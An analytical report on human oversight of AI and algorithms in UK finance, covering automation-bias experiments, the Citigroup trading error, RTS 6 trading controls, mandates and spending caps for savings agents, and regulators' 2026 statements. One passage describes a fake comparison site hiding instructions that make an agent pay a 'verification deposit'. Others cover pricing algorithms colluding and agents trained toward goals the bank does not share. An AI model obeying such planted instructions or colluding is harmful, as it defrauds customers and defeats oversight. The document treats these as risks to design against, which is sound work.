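In June the consortium discussed another proposal, an "execution boundary" between the language model's reasoning and the actions that ordinary software carries out. For example, an agent could recommend a refund of any size, but a conventional program would pay no more than £50, and only to the account on file. Small refunds wouldn't need a reviewer's approval. But a customer owed £80 would have to wait for a reviewer, and the program can't determine whether a £40 refund was deserved.

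Consortium members also suggested more wargaming, in which staff try to anticipate bad outcomes and test how a system responds to unexpected inputs. A bank could spend a day inventing customers such as the aunt and her nephew and testing its chatbot on them. This finds some problems before customers do, but only those that staff can imagine.

One of the consortium's working groups proposed four steps for handling failures that happen anyway: identify the type of failure, detect it from signals the firm can observe, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls prepared in advance. In the case of the overnight update to the complaints tool, the type of failure is a changed model and the signal is the jump in rejections. The evidence could be a batch of old complaints with known outcomes, and the control could be a rule that sends every rejection to staff.

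Software checks don't remove the need for people. A law firm observed on Mondaq that most of the extra safeguards firms build into AI, such as alerts, performance monitoring and blocks on certain actions, involve some human intervention and judgement. An alert is useful only if somebody reads it, so a bank that replaces ten reviewers with a monitoring system may still need three skilled people to run it.

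Some regulators seem ready to put less weight on the review step. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. This is an improvement if it stops firms from treating a reviewer's click as proof of control. But accountability works mainly by changing what managers do, and naming a responsible manager doesn't stop any of the day's 44 errors unless she pays for a better filter or more reviewers.

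In its *Response to call for views* (2025), the banks' trade body UK Finance saw merit in reviewing some payments rules, to add flexibility and update safeguards for AI agents that buy things on customers' behalf. It also wanted firms and regulators to explore together how existing frameworks apply to agents. New payments rules would probably affect how customers authorise their agents more than how a bank's staff review the outputs of the bank's AI.

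Pan argued that the industry needs evidence on where human intervention catches material problems, where it changes what the AI was going to do, and where it only adds delay. He accepted that a bank may keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. A bank with good review records already has much of this evidence. For each checkpoint, it can count how many outputs reviewers changed, how many of those changes later proved right, and how long customers waited. If reviewers change one decision in 2,000 at the lending checkpoint and one in 15 at the complaints checkpoint, the bank has a reason to move people from lending to complaints, provided it has first planted some errors in the lending queue to check that the underwriters are still reading the outputs.

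## How well people catch AI errors

A lender that plants known errors in its underwriters' queue should expect them to miss some. In most experiments, people accept a good deal of wrong advice from machines, and experts do too. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that much of the other writing on oversight is conceptual. Very little of the evidence comes from people doing their normal jobs at a bank, so it is a better guide to how review fails than to how often this happens in UK finance.

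### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from this bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an underwriter refuses the plumber because the model's output was "refuse". In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine didn't flag, such as a forged payslip.

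Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Classifying a mammogram is a fine judgement with nothing to check it against, so an underwriter who can compare an income estimate with a payslip might do better.

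People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so its reviewers may become worse at catching them. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) found a similar effect among professional recruiters. Those who had a better AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than those who had a deliberately imperfect one.

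If reviewers become less careful when a model improves, they could cancel out the benefit. Suppose a model makes 100 errors a month and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 20 reach customers. A new version makes only 50, but the reviewers relax and catch 60%, so 20 still reach customers.

Time pressure makes this worse. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and found, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they were busy with other tasks. They also found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it, which is discouraging for firms that rely mainly on training their reviewers.

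A long run of approval requests has a similar effect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, but it offers no measurements. There are measurements from hospitals, where Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts their prescribing software produced. Many of those overrides were correct because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, and seeing so many irrelevant alerts is probably how doctors learned to dismiss them.

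Reviewers may also lose the skill that review depends on. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain part of the fall. An underwriter who spends years approving a model's income estimates could similarly become worse at making her own.

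Finally, overruling an AI can be risky for the reviewer. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors, a doctor who had received advice from an AI and whose patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. Bank staff may well expect the same from their managers, though nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment in banking.

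### 1,411 professionals and a biased AI

The largest relevant experiment with financial staff comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire.

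The applicants were real people who had earlier done a short task. Those in the lending version had received the equivalent of about €4.30, which tripled in value, and had decided how much to send back. Those in the hiring version had added up numbers for five minutes. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

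People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning made no apparent difference. Without AI, the professionals had tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also moved choices against Italians. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the discrimination, even though the overseers knew about it.

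Automation bias alone doesn't explain this result, because people followed both AIs only weakly. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use a machine's advice, and that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The Commission's own summaries describe the result differently, but both fit the data, since people followed the two AIs equally little. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI, while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one.

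A reviewer who distrusts the model isn't necessarily a good check on it. Suppose a lending model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and an underwriter who can't tell which are wrong overrules 30% of the total. She corrects 15 errors but also overrules 285 correct recommendations. Her review is useful only if she overrules a much higher share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones.

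The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The interviewees were volunteers, and the experiment was very different from real lending because the sums were small, nobody's job depended on the result, and participants chose between two strangers instead of approving a recommendation about one.

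HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people followed a biased AI much more closely. The 528 participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, with simulated AI suggestions that favoured some racial groups, and their choices mirrored the bias. But the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow the AI without passing over a better one. People may rely on AI most when they have no strong reason to prefer another option, as with many borderline loan applications.

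### When an explanation hides the error

Research published by the FCA suggests that explaining a model's decision to reviewers can make them worse at catching its errors. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 8,860 UK adults each saw five imaginary credit applications that had been decided with an algorithm's help. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision. Two of the decisions were right and three were wrong.

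The researchers randomly gave each person one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest listed the data available to the algorithm. The fullest also showed which facts mattered most and the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

| | Data list only | With the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged a decision based on incorrect data | 92% | 92% |
| Challenged a decision that relied too much on one fact | 77% | 59% |
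| Challenged a decision that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 76% |
| Thought they had enough information | 62% | 78% |

People given the fullest explanation felt better informed but caught fewer errors. Belton and colleagues suggest that once people could see the rule, they checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the rule was sensible. The plumber's underwriter could easily do the same with a rule about falling income.

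The participants were members of the public imagining themselves as the applicant, so the percentages don't transfer to trained underwriters. The test was also easier than real review in one important respect, because three of every five decisions were wrong and participants had been warned that the algorithm could make mistakes. Errors in a real queue are usually much rarer.

Something similar happens when people check AI agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people looked for mistakes in an agent's work. They missed small errors that had large effects when they used the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more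 accurate. A bank that judged the new display by its reviewers' speed and satisfaction would therefore overestimate its benefit.

Explanations help when they make the answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. People relied less on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the proposed route quick to verify. In lending, a link to the twelve payslips behind an income estimate might help an underwriter in this way more than a paragraph about why the applicant seems risky, because she can add up the payslips herself.

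Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested another approach, using designs that make people think first, for example by asking them to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In their experiment with 199 people, participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they only received an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a bank that lets reviewers choose their own design may end up with a less effective one.

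### Whether a person improves on the AI

A lender that already uses a model has to ask whether the model and an underwriter together do better than the model alone. The usual benchmark is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an underwriter does.

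They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). If the better of the two averages 70 marks and scores typically vary by 10 marks, a g of −0.23 means the combination averages about 67.7.

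The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding the person made things worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, in which the AI was equally accurate each time:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
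| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong, so people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell when to overrule an AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that the losses would disappear. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found similar losses in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35).

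The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without a few unusual experiments, so the figure doesn't show that the problem has got worse. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a model from a second company found no wrong figures in another 30.

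The 2026 analysis found better results where the person and the AI did different parts of the job. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work this way with parts assigned in advance. Explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone in the 2026 analysis, but had made no significant difference in the 2024 one. Neither 2026 finding shows cause and effect, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

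These results suggest that adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily improve an AI's decisions. If a lending model is already more accurate than the underwriters, letting them overrule it whenever they choose will probably lower its average accuracy. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and a bank may reasonably accept a few more small mistakes to catch one that would ruin a customer. Few of these experiments measured that trade-off. The results are also consistent with sending underwriters only the cases they judge better than the model does. HIIG, a German research institute studying people's role in automated lending, likewise considers human judgement most valuable in ambiguous cases.

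### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

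The trader did check the order. One field on the screen normally showed the order's value, but its price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The other 646 were soft warnings, which the trader could dismiss with one click without reading them. One soft warning was about the size of the whole order, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because the price was missing. The trader dismissed the soft warnings, then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, more than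 3,000 times the intended sale.

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader entered it | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | $248 billion |
| The trader approved the rest | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automated controls suspended orders after selling began | $163 billion |
| The firm actually sold | $1.4 billion |

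About $25 billion of orders could still be executed. The firm sold only a small part because the trading software was spreading the sales over the day.

Two teams should have noticed. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about individual orders above $25 million but didn't escalate them. European share prices were falling, and the desk rang other traders and read the news to find out why. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

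By then the trader had already found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate system that showed the desk's overall position, expecting to see a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices. Instead it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, which was growing quickly. The trader went back, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10. One European share index had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale, and the firm lost $48 million. The Bank of England announced that the two regulators had fined the firm a combined £61.6 million.

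Hard blocks and automatic suspensions stopped more than nine-tenths of the order, while the warnings shown to people stopped none of it. But people had chosen the software's limits, so its performance also depended on their decisions. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013. London had no such block, which would have stopped the whole order. In March 2020 staff had also raised the price move needed to suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

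The case is good evidence about approval screens. The trader had just checked the order and believed it was right, so asking for a second click added almost no protection. The trader caught the error only after looking at figures from another system, which didn't depend on the broken field. An underwriter who relies on a model's own summary to confirm its refusal is in much the same position as the trader at the second pop-up. But no AI was involved and a person made the original mistake, so the case can't show how often people catch a model's errors. No one knows how many other bad orders the pop-up had prevented, either.

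### False assurance and the blame for mistakes

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 such policies, which typically allow a government to use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person oversees it. But the evidence suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement then makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use, when officials might otherwise have rejected it. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the person overseeing the algorithm, who had little control over the process, rather than those who chose and built the algorithm.

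Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure, despite having little control over it, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An underwriter with 105 seconds for each case could easily become one, because her name is on the approval even though the lender decides how many cases she gets.

UK financial rules limit this shift of blame, because the firm and its senior managers stay responsible whichever employee made the error. In the Citigroup case, both regulators traced the accident to the trader's typing error, but they fined the firm because its controls should have stopped it, and neither notice names the trader. Junior staff have less protection inside the firm. Conduct rules on skill and care apply to nearly all of them, and an employer looking for a simple explanation may prefer to blame a careless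 reviewer rather than a bad process that its own managers designed.

The criticism that human oversight gives false assurance is harder to answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, notes that a record containing only "accept" or "reject" can't show whether reviewers checked the work or rubber-stamped it, yet a long list of approvals may reassure a board.

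Human involvement can also reassure customers. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank. Some customers received investment advice from an AI alone, while for others a human adviser had the final say. The adviser's involvement didn't make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially for riskier investments. This left them better off because the advice was good. The adviser's involvement mainly made the advice more appealing, rather than persuading customers that a person and an AI together gave better advice. If the advice had been bad, the same appeal would presumably have harmed them.

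Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an organisation would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the proposed oversight works before anyone relied on it. He also wanted the public to have a say, which makes more sense for a government department than for a bank, but the rest of his proposal would apply to banks quite easily. At present, no rule requires a UK lender to measure how many errors its reviewers catch before counting their review as a safeguard.

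### When review works

Defenders of human review can reply that many of the failures happened under poor conditions. The professionals in the Commission's experiment got no feedback, the radiologists had nothing to check the suggestions against, and Citigroup's trader faced 711 warnings at once. If a firm changes the conditions, it should get better results. The evidence supports some conditions much better than others:

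| Condition | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is better than the AI at the cases she sees | Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis: combinations beat both person and AI when the person was stronger | As models improve, fewer cases may qualify |
| She decides before seeing the AI's answer | Buçinca and colleagues: less reliance on wrong advice | It takes longer, and people dislike it |
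| She can check the answer more easily than work it out | Vasconcelos and colleagues: explanations helped when they made checking easy | Many lending judgements have no quick check |
| The person and the AI do different parts of the work | Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis: better results with divided work | An association, not proof of cause |
| Errors aren't extremely rare in what she reviews | Wolfe and colleagues: far fewer misses when targets were common | The task was finding objects in pictures |
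| Limits that she can't override back up the warnings | Citigroup: hard blocks and suspensions worked where warnings failed | One case, and it involved no AI |

Other proposals are sensible but less well tested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends training reviewers in the kinds of error to expect, moving them between tasks, and giving the work only to people with the expertise to judge it. The EU Policy Lab wants reviewers to have clear guidance on when to overrule the AI, and data on their own performance and possible biases. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training is a reason not to rely on training alone. But their review predates language models, and training people to spot a particular fault may work better than telling them to be careful.

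Planting errors, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends, both measures reviewers' performance and makes errors less rare. Wolfe's group later found that after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, people missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans for much the same reasons.

The conditions that help reviewers catch errors can also conflict. A filter that sends reviewers only suspicious cases makes errors more common in their queue, but those cases may be the ones people find hardest. Asking an underwriter to decide before she sees the AI's recommendation protects her from being swayed by a wrong one, but if this doubles the time each case takes, a lender with the same staff must either review half as many cases or let staff rush.

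A lender could test these trade-offs on its own underwriters. It could hide the model's recommendation from half of them until they have made a decision, show it to the other half from the start, and plant 200 errors in each group's queue. If one group catches 150 and the other 120, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, provided enough underwriters took part that one or two careless people couldn't explain it. The test would take a few weeks, and the lender would have to correct the planted errors before any decision reached a customer.

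## Overseeing trading algorithms and AI agents that act too fast for review

An underwriter with only 105 seconds for each loan application can still stop a bad decision before it reaches the customer. A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders in that time, too many for anyone to approve one by one. People therefore have to do most of the oversight beforehand, by deciding what the algorithm may do and what will stop it. UK trading firms have worked this way for years, and the same approach suits AI agents that move money.

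### One faulty algorithm, control by control

The main rules are in RTS 6, a technical standard the UK inherited from the EU. The PRA's 2018 supervisory statement on algorithmic trading adds expectations for banks, such as keeping an inventory of their algorithms. The requirements apply whether or not an algorithm uses AI.

Suppose a bank's algorithm has to sell 2 million shares, worth about £5 each, for a client over a day. It normally sends an order for 1,000 shares every 15 seconds. After a software update, it stops recording completed sales, so it appears to be far behind schedule. It speeds up to 20 orders a second, selling £100,000 of shares every second.

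RTS 6 requires the bank to test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from live markets before launch, and to check that it won't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The bank must also stress-test its systems with twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. Testing might still miss a fault in how the algorithm records confirmations if the simulated exchange confirms every sale perfectly.

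Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise the launch, and the bank must set limits on the algorithm's first live use. If the bank confined the new version to £500,000 of sales a day, the fault would be embarrassing but would cost it little money.

Once the algorithm is live, pre-trade limits block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. These limits wouldn't stop the faulty orders here, because each is for only £5,000 at a normal price. The bank must also limit how many messages the algorithm sends and how often it repeats a strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit on repeats, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

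The trader in charge and independent risk staff must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds. If they see a problem, they can use the kill function, which immediately cancels any or all of the bank's unexecuted orders. It can't reverse completed sales, so the delay matters:

| What stops the algorithm | Time taken | Shares sold by then |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit of 200 orders | 10 seconds | £1 million |
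| A trader who sees the alert after 5 seconds and takes a minute to use the kill function | 65 seconds | £6.5 million |
| A trader who first rings the technology team | 3 minutes | £18 million |

In the last case, the bank has sold £8 million of shares that the client never asked it to sell, and it has to buy them back at whatever price it can get.

A fault much like this one cost the American firm Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from seven servers where it was working correctly. As in the Citigroup case, a hard limit would have been more useful than another warning.

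After trading, the bank compares its records with those of the trading venues. Every year it must also assess and validate its algorithms and controls. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of these controls at principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It found improvements since its 2018 review, but also weak documentation and some compliance teams with too little technical knowledge to challenge the people who built the algorithms. These weaknesses are serious because the system relies on people setting the right limits in advance.

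Algorithms that recalibrate themselves are a problem here too, because no single change may be substantial enough to trigger new tests under RTS 6.

### A mandate for an agent that moves savings

An AI agent needs much the same controls, which a firm can set out in a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do on someone's behalf. Suppose a woman has £23,000 in an account that pays 1% interest. She lets her bank's agent move up to £20,000 of it to accounts that pay 4%. The mandate might look like this:

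| Part of the mandate | What it says | Closest control in trading |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent may read her balances and pay only into savings accounts in her own name | The markets an algorithm may trade in |
| Limits | £2,000 per transfer and £5,000 per day | Limits on order size and repeated orders |
| Log | Every transfer, the rates the agent compared and the version of the model | Records of orders |
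| Stop conditions | Three refused transfers in an hour, a balance below £3,000, or an instruction from her | Automatic shut-off and the kill function |
| Human approval | She approves each new account, and any step she can't easily reverse | Authorisation before launch |

The cap on each transfer isn't enough by itself, because an agent could still make ten transfers of £2,000 in a minute, just as the faulty algorithm did its damage through small orders. With a daily cap of £5,000 as well, moving the £20,000 takes four days. The delay costs her about £2.50 in interest, but if a fraudster tricks the agent on the first day, she can lose at most £5,000 that day.

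Ordinary payment software should enforce these caps, just as it could enforce a £50 limit on an agent's refunds, because the agent may follow hostile instructions. For example, a fake comparison website could contain hidden instructions to pay a "verification deposit". The agent might follow them, but the payment software would refuse to pay any recipient the customer hadn't approved.

Limits on amounts don't cover every kind of harm. If an agent withdraws £2,000 from a customer's cash ISA, a tax-free account, and pays it into another of her accounts instead of using the official transfer process, she may permanently lose the tax benefit on that money. The bank therefore has to identify irreversible steps by what they do rather than by the amount involved.

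Stopping an agent can also cause harm if it is halfway through a task. A trading desk can usually cancel its unexecuted orders and then work out what it owns. But if the savings agent has emptied one account and not yet put the money in another, a sudden stop could leave the customer unable to pay her rent. The bank should decide in advance where her money goes when the agent stops.

The bank also needs a limit across all its customers. If 100,000 of them use the agent and an update sends their money to the wrong type of account, the agent can move £500 million in a day without exceeding anyone's personal cap. A limit on the total amount moved per hour would catch the error much sooner.

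Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the blog for Bank of England staff, suggested building some of these controls into the payment system. Authorities could require people to register digital wallets that agents control, restrict what the wallets may pay for, and cap their payments. They could also prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency. The post calls this "reversible unhobbling", meaning that authorities give AI systems access to tools and can later withdraw it. These staff proposals are not rules, but they address a weakness of mandates, which is that each firm sets its own.

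### What regulators said about agents in late 2026

The woman might prefer a technology company's agent that searches the whole market. Her bank would then have no control over how the agent works and could only decide whether to give it access.

The four regulators' statement of 30 October was about such personal agents, and it kept responsibility with the organisation that deploys an agent. The regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum had said in April that it wanted to develop a coordinated approach to agents, according to MLex's *Closer coordination on agentic AI adoption, risks sought by UK digital regulators* (2026).

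The FCA followed in November with guidance on agentic products. According to The Paypers, its main concern was agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Some of these products need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they change. A company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. The FCA said it would use its powers against companies that provide regulated services without authorisation.

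Authorised firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress. They should also prepare for AI agents that act for customers. A bank has to work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

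Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an agent, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to accounts. This protects customers from impostors, but it can also benefit the bank. Mills estimates that people in the UK hold £300 billion in low-interest accounts. A bank that pays 1% has an incentive to call even safe savings agents unsafe, because they could move customers' money to accounts that pay more.

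The FCA is also working on a framework for agents that covers their identity, the authority customers delegate to them, accountability, and how they carry out transactions. Until it is ready, each bank must decide for itself what counts as proof of a customer's permission.

On 19 October, the FCA announced that incident reporting would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Jessica Rusu said at the time that near-miss reporting for agents was both a regulatory priority and an emerging national security priority. The scope of the reporting depends on what the FCA counts as significant.

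The savings agent shows why the threshold matters. If it tries to send £2,100 and the cap blocks the payment, the control has worked and nobody needs a report. But if the agent tries to pay the fake "verification deposit" and only the list of approved recipients prevents it, the bank has learned that strangers can control its agent. Nobody lost money in either case, and a simple count of blocked payments would not distinguish them. If 200,000 customers' agents each hit a cap once a month, a rule that covered every blocked payment would generate 200,000 trivial reports a month, making the serious cases hard to find.

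Firms may also hesitate to report a near miss that a regulator could later use as evidence of weak controls. Aviation has reduced this problem by letting pilots and other staff report in confidence. The FCA would find it harder to offer the same protection because it also fines firms.

### Hall's argument from delegation

In November 2026, Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee gave a speech that treated autonomous trading agents as a new case of the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a bank, delegates work to an agent, such as a trader, but the two may want different things, and the principal can't watch everything the agent does. For example, a trader who shares in profits but not in losses may take risks that the bank would refuse. Similarly, an AI agent's training may have rewarded it for something slightly different from what the bank wants. Hall concluded that no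 new regulation was needed.

The Bank of England has warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity, the ease with which people can buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Hall, speaking for himself rather than the Bank, had set out much of the reasoning earlier in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he said that a manager who chooses a highly complex trading engine over a simpler one is responsible for any problem that the difference causes. He wanted firms to use limits and a kill switch, which he later also recommended to MPs, and to test trading algorithms alongside other agents in simulated markets, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*.

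The comparison with human traders partly supports Hall's view. Banks have long controlled traders they can't fully understand by limiting their positions, watching their results and separating them from the staff who record their trades. These controls also work on software. But banks also defer traders' bonuses and threaten them with dismissal, and a trader who manipulates a market can go to prison. These penalties don't deter an AI agent, so they have to deter its manager, who may not have known what the agent was learning.

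The existing rules are difficult to apply to collusion between algorithms. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If two banks' trading agents did something similar, each bank's log would show ordinary orders within its limits. Competition and market abuse law would still apply to the banks, but an investigator would find no message, meeting or agreement. Banks could look for collusion by testing agents together, as Hall suggested, though a bank can't easily include a rival's secret agent.

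Mills's doubts about the observer role, in which people only monitor results, raise another problem. If a firm can't show that anyone had meaningful control, it is hard to tell whether a manager was careful or just lucky. A bank could not show such control with a log of five million transfers that nobody opened.

Drills could provide better evidence. The bank could introduce faults into a copy of its savings agent without warning the staff on duty, then record how long they took to notice and stop it. If they stopped 18 of 20 faulty agents within a minute, and the hourly limit contained the other two, the bank would have decent evidence that it could control the system without anyone approving individual transfers. The drill would test only the faults that somebody had thought to introduce.

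### When many agents fail together

Hall's argument is strongest for one firm and its own agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, had taken a less settled view in June, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described this as a potential shift towards rules specific to AI, though Breeden had said only that such measures might be needed. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill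 switch ahead of regulation*.

Breeden was concerned about many agents responding to the same trigger in the same way. Suppose 20 banks each use an agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is less than one in a hundred trillion. If all 20 agents run on the same model and the failures come from that model, there is a 1% chance each day that all 20 fail together. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would see the same 1% failure rate in both cases.

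Real banks would fall somewhere in between, because they give models different instructions, data and limits. But a limit that protects one firm can harm others. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. US regulators found that many firms' automated systems had paused as prices fell, which was sensible for each firm but left the market with few buyers. Share futures stopped falling after their exchange halted trading in them for five seconds, which is fairly good evidence for controls that apply to every firm at once.

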